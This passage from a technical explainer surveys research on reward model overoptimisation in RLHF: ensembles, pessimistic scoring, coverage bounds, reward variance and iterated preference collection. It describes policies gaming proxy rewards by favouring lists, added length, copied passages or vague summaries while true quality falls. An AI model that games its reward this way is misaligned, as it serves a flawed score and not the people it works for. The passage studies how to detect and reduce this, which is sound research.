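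Feature directions missing from the training pairs could produce such errors. If the pairs hardly vary in length, the proxy's weight on length is mostly noise, and it may be positive even though judges would dislike very long responses. A policy can first raise its score by becoming more accurate, which the judges also like. Once its responses are fully correct, it can raise the score further only by making them longer, and the gold reward falls.

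On responses far from the training data, the features may also no longer represent what they did in training. The gold-model experiments can't separate these causes, but one can test whether reward models that agree on responses similar to the training data still agree on dissimilar ones.

### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size.

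One task used human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, and another used human comparisons of chatbot responses from part of Anthropic's dataset. The third scored whether a news summary agreed with its source. On held-out comparisons, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy for Reddit summaries and 69.2% for chatbot responses, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. The 25 models were therefore nearly indistinguishable by held-out accuracy, the usual measure.

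The reward models often disagreed about which summary was best. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two of the largest models picked the same winner 26% of the time if their pretraining differed and 43% of the time if they shared it.

The Gaussian formula describes these disagreements surprisingly well. If one model selects the responses and another scores them, the second model's score should rise by R times as much as the first's, where R is now the correlation between the two models' scores. The arccosine formula then predicts how often they rank a pair differently. The correlations below follow from the average scores that Eisenstein and colleagues published for the largest models, assuming that all the models' scores have about the same spread.

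| Task | Pretraining | R from best-of-2 | R from the largest N | Pairs ranked differently, predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Same | 0.90 | 0.89 | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Different | 0.76 | 0.76 | 22.3% | 21.9% |
| Chatbot responses | Same | 0.90 | 0.89 | 14.4% | 14.0% |
| Chatbot responses | Different | 0.82 | 0.81 | 19.3% | 18.8% |

The largest N was 64 for summaries and 32 for chatbot responses. R hardly changes over this range, so mild selection stays close to the idealised case.

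The table also shows that disagreement between models is a weaker test of convergence when only the fine-tuning seed varies. If two models make independent errors and each has correlation R with the true reward, their correlation with each other is R². For Reddit summaries, this would put the boundary error at about 10% using models with the same pretraining, and about 16% using models with different pretraining. Even the higher figure is too low if all the models share some mistakes.

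Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-64 does. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties and scored the results with a larger reward model. These are the scores for chatbot responses when the smallest reward models guided training. Each ensemble averages the scores of five models.

| KL penalty | One reward model | Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble, different pretraining seeds |
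|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

When a policy is trained against one reward model, its score collapses as the penalty weakens. Training against an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds delays the fall and makes it smaller, but doesn't prevent it. With the largest reward models, the score of the policy trained against the ensemble was still rising at the weakest penalty tested.

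The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. Using a separate language model, PaLM 2, to judge the responses instead revealed more cases in which further training made the policy worse.

### What ensembles miss

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits in the trained policies. About half of the chatbot policy's responses were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary makes fewer claims that can be wrong. Policies trained against ensembles of reward models with different pretraining still had all these habits, because the models in each ensemble rewarded the same ones.

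The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where their members disagree, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move to a region where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. The reward models have not been tested on comparisons from that region, so their agreement there reflects only what they have in common.

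Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion two months earlier. They trained five small proxies on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, varying only the fine-tuning seed. When they used the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a multiple of the variance, the gold score under best-of-N did not fall even at N = 12,500. Averaging alone did not prevent a fall when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the first two rules also needed a small KL penalty, but a single proxy needed one 20 times larger to prevent a fall and still ended up with a lower gold score.

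The different source of labels may explain part of the contrast. A gold model is itself a reward model, so it may share the proxies' bias toward lists or length, and scoring responses with it can't expose a bias that it also favors. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and inspected the responses. Their evidence is therefore more relevant to a developer who wants to please people, and it suggests that ensembles reduce the problem but don't solve it.

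### Coverage and pessimism

Theory can identify which responses a reward model has enough training data to score accurately. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied linear rewards with fixed features, as in the perceptron model. They proved that maximum likelihood estimates the weights well only in directions that vary among the training pairs, so a policy that always chooses the highest-scoring response can still fail.

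Suppose annotators have compared response A with B thousands of times, but C with A only once, and A is better than B. If C's true reward is 1 lower than A's, C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. When it does, maximum likelihood ranks C above A and the policy always chooses C. The expected loss is 0.27, however many more times annotators compare A with B. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which the expected loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many comparisons are made.

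Their remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each policy by the lowest average reward that the data reasonably allow. For a single response with features φ, this gives

w·(φ − v) − c‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ − v)‖,

where w is the estimated weight vector, v is a reference response, Σ is the covariance of the feature differences in the training pairs, and c shrinks as 1/√n. The second term is large when a response differs from the reference in ways that the training pairs rarely do. In the small example, C gets a heavy deduction because only one comparison supports it.

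The reference is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Without it, a feature that all responses share could make every score look very uncertain. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

The loss of the pessimistic policy is then at most proportional to

√(d/n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖,

where φ* is the average feature vector of the best responses. The last factor measures coverage. If the best responses differ from the reference in a direction with variance 1, it equals the size of the difference. If the variance is 0.01, it is ten times larger, and the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons. Only the best responses have to be well covered, since poorly covered bad ones get low scores anyway.

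Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed best-of-N without assuming a linear reward. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses, and scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Compared with a good target policy, best-of-N loses at most about

C log(1/ε)/N + √N ε,

up to constants. Here C measures how much more likely the target's responses are under the target than under the starting policy. If the target picks only from the best sixteenth of the starting policy's responses, C is 16. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good response. The second grows with N because best-of-N can make an overrated response N times as likely, which raises the mean squared error to as much as Nε².

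For C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest at N ≈ 600, where it is about 0.37. With noisy labels and fixed features, ε falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The best N therefore grows only as n^(1/3), so doubling it takes eight times as many comparisons. These are worst-case figures, and with Gaussian errors a much larger N would be safe.

Huang and colleagues also propose a pessimistic alternative, which picks each response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of always keeping the top one. The bound then becomes about √C ε, or 0.04 in the same example, and doesn't get worse as N grows. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while that of the pessimistic method levelled off.

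The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF is a crude form of pessimism, since it discourages unfamiliar responses whether or not the reward model is right about them. More refined forms depend on a good estimate of uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these methods account for the limited number of comparisons but not for flaws in the pretrained features.

### The same boundary can teach at different speeds

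A policy can learn slowly even from a reward model with a perfect decision boundary. If the reward model ranks the policy's own responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the policy gets almost no signal about how to change. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these scores differ as reward variance, and proves that the time reinforcement learning needs for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer.

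One experiment tested this by using a large reward model as the gold standard and squeezing its scores together without changing any ranking. The squeezed version had 100% accuracy, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than proxies with 59% to 66% accuracy on the policy's responses. In the first few passes through the prompts, training on some proxies even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

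After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial squeezed model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates one language model's responses well may give nearly equal scores to another's. In the experiments, the best reward model differed between language models. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

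### Rare responses with high costs

Some dangerous responses may be missing from the data. If a type of response occurs once in a million, there is a 71% chance that Anthropic's dataset of 340,000 responses contains no examples of it. But if the reward model overrates that type enough to score it above the other samples, best-of-10,000 will return it for 1% of prompts. Reinforcement learning could make it even more common.

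In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) proves a related result about agents, human or artificial, that try to agree on how good different states of the world are. In the hardest case, two agents differ only about states with a tiny total probability ν. Any method in which they estimate each other's beliefs by sampling needs at least on the order of 1/ν samples. If ν shrinks exponentially with the number of possible states, the required number of samples grows exponentially too.

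Nayebi proves a worst-case result for one family of methods and concludes that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of tasks. That conclusion is too strong for reward models, which can generalise to responses they have never seen. But Nayebi is right that developers should concentrate oversight on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm instead of spreading it evenly.

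### Collecting comparisons from the new policy

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the trained policy's responses, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and repeat. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 both improved significantly with this approach.

In the perceptron model, each round restarts part of the learning curve. The student has learned almost nothing about directions in which the old pairs hardly varied, but it keeps what it has learned about the others. If the new responses differ in ten such directions, reducing the boundary error within them to 5% takes about 2,000 comparisons at β = 1.

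The information about a feature's weight is roughly proportional to the number of comparisons times the feature's variance. If the variance is 0.01 in the old comparisons and 1 in the new ones, 1,000 new comparisons determine the weight as precisely as 100,000 old ones. The old comparisons are still needed for the other features, so it makes sense to train on both.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a general error bound. One term in the bound measures the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's responses. Collecting comparisons of responses closer to the policy's reduces this term. The bound doesn't give the number of labels needed.

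To measure the effect of such comparisons, Razin and colleagues replaced some of the pairs in a public dataset with pairs from the policy they were about to train, keeping the number of prompts fixed.

| Share of prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
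| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A reward model trained only on the public dataset performs best on that dataset and worst on the responses it will have to score in use. Replacing half of the pairs brings most of the improvement on those responses, with almost no loss on the dataset's own. Replacing the last quarter adds little improvement and lowers performance on the dataset's responses by ten points.

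Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested collecting preference data repeatedly over four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy and a new policy. The gold score rose and the proxies became harder to exploit, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

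Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. Part of the advantage probably comes from having more data, since the pooled set reached 4,000 comparisons by the last round. Gao and colleagues found that proxies learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so the latest 1,000 may have been too few.

Fresh comparisons can also fail to test a pattern the policy has already learned. If all its responses are lists, the feature difference for lists is zero in every new pair, so the labels can't show whether people like lists. Comparing new responses with older ones avoids this. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest labelling pairs with the feature differences that the existing data cover least well.

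This blind spot may help explain another result from Wolf and colleagues. Restarting from the original policy in each round was reliable, while policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.
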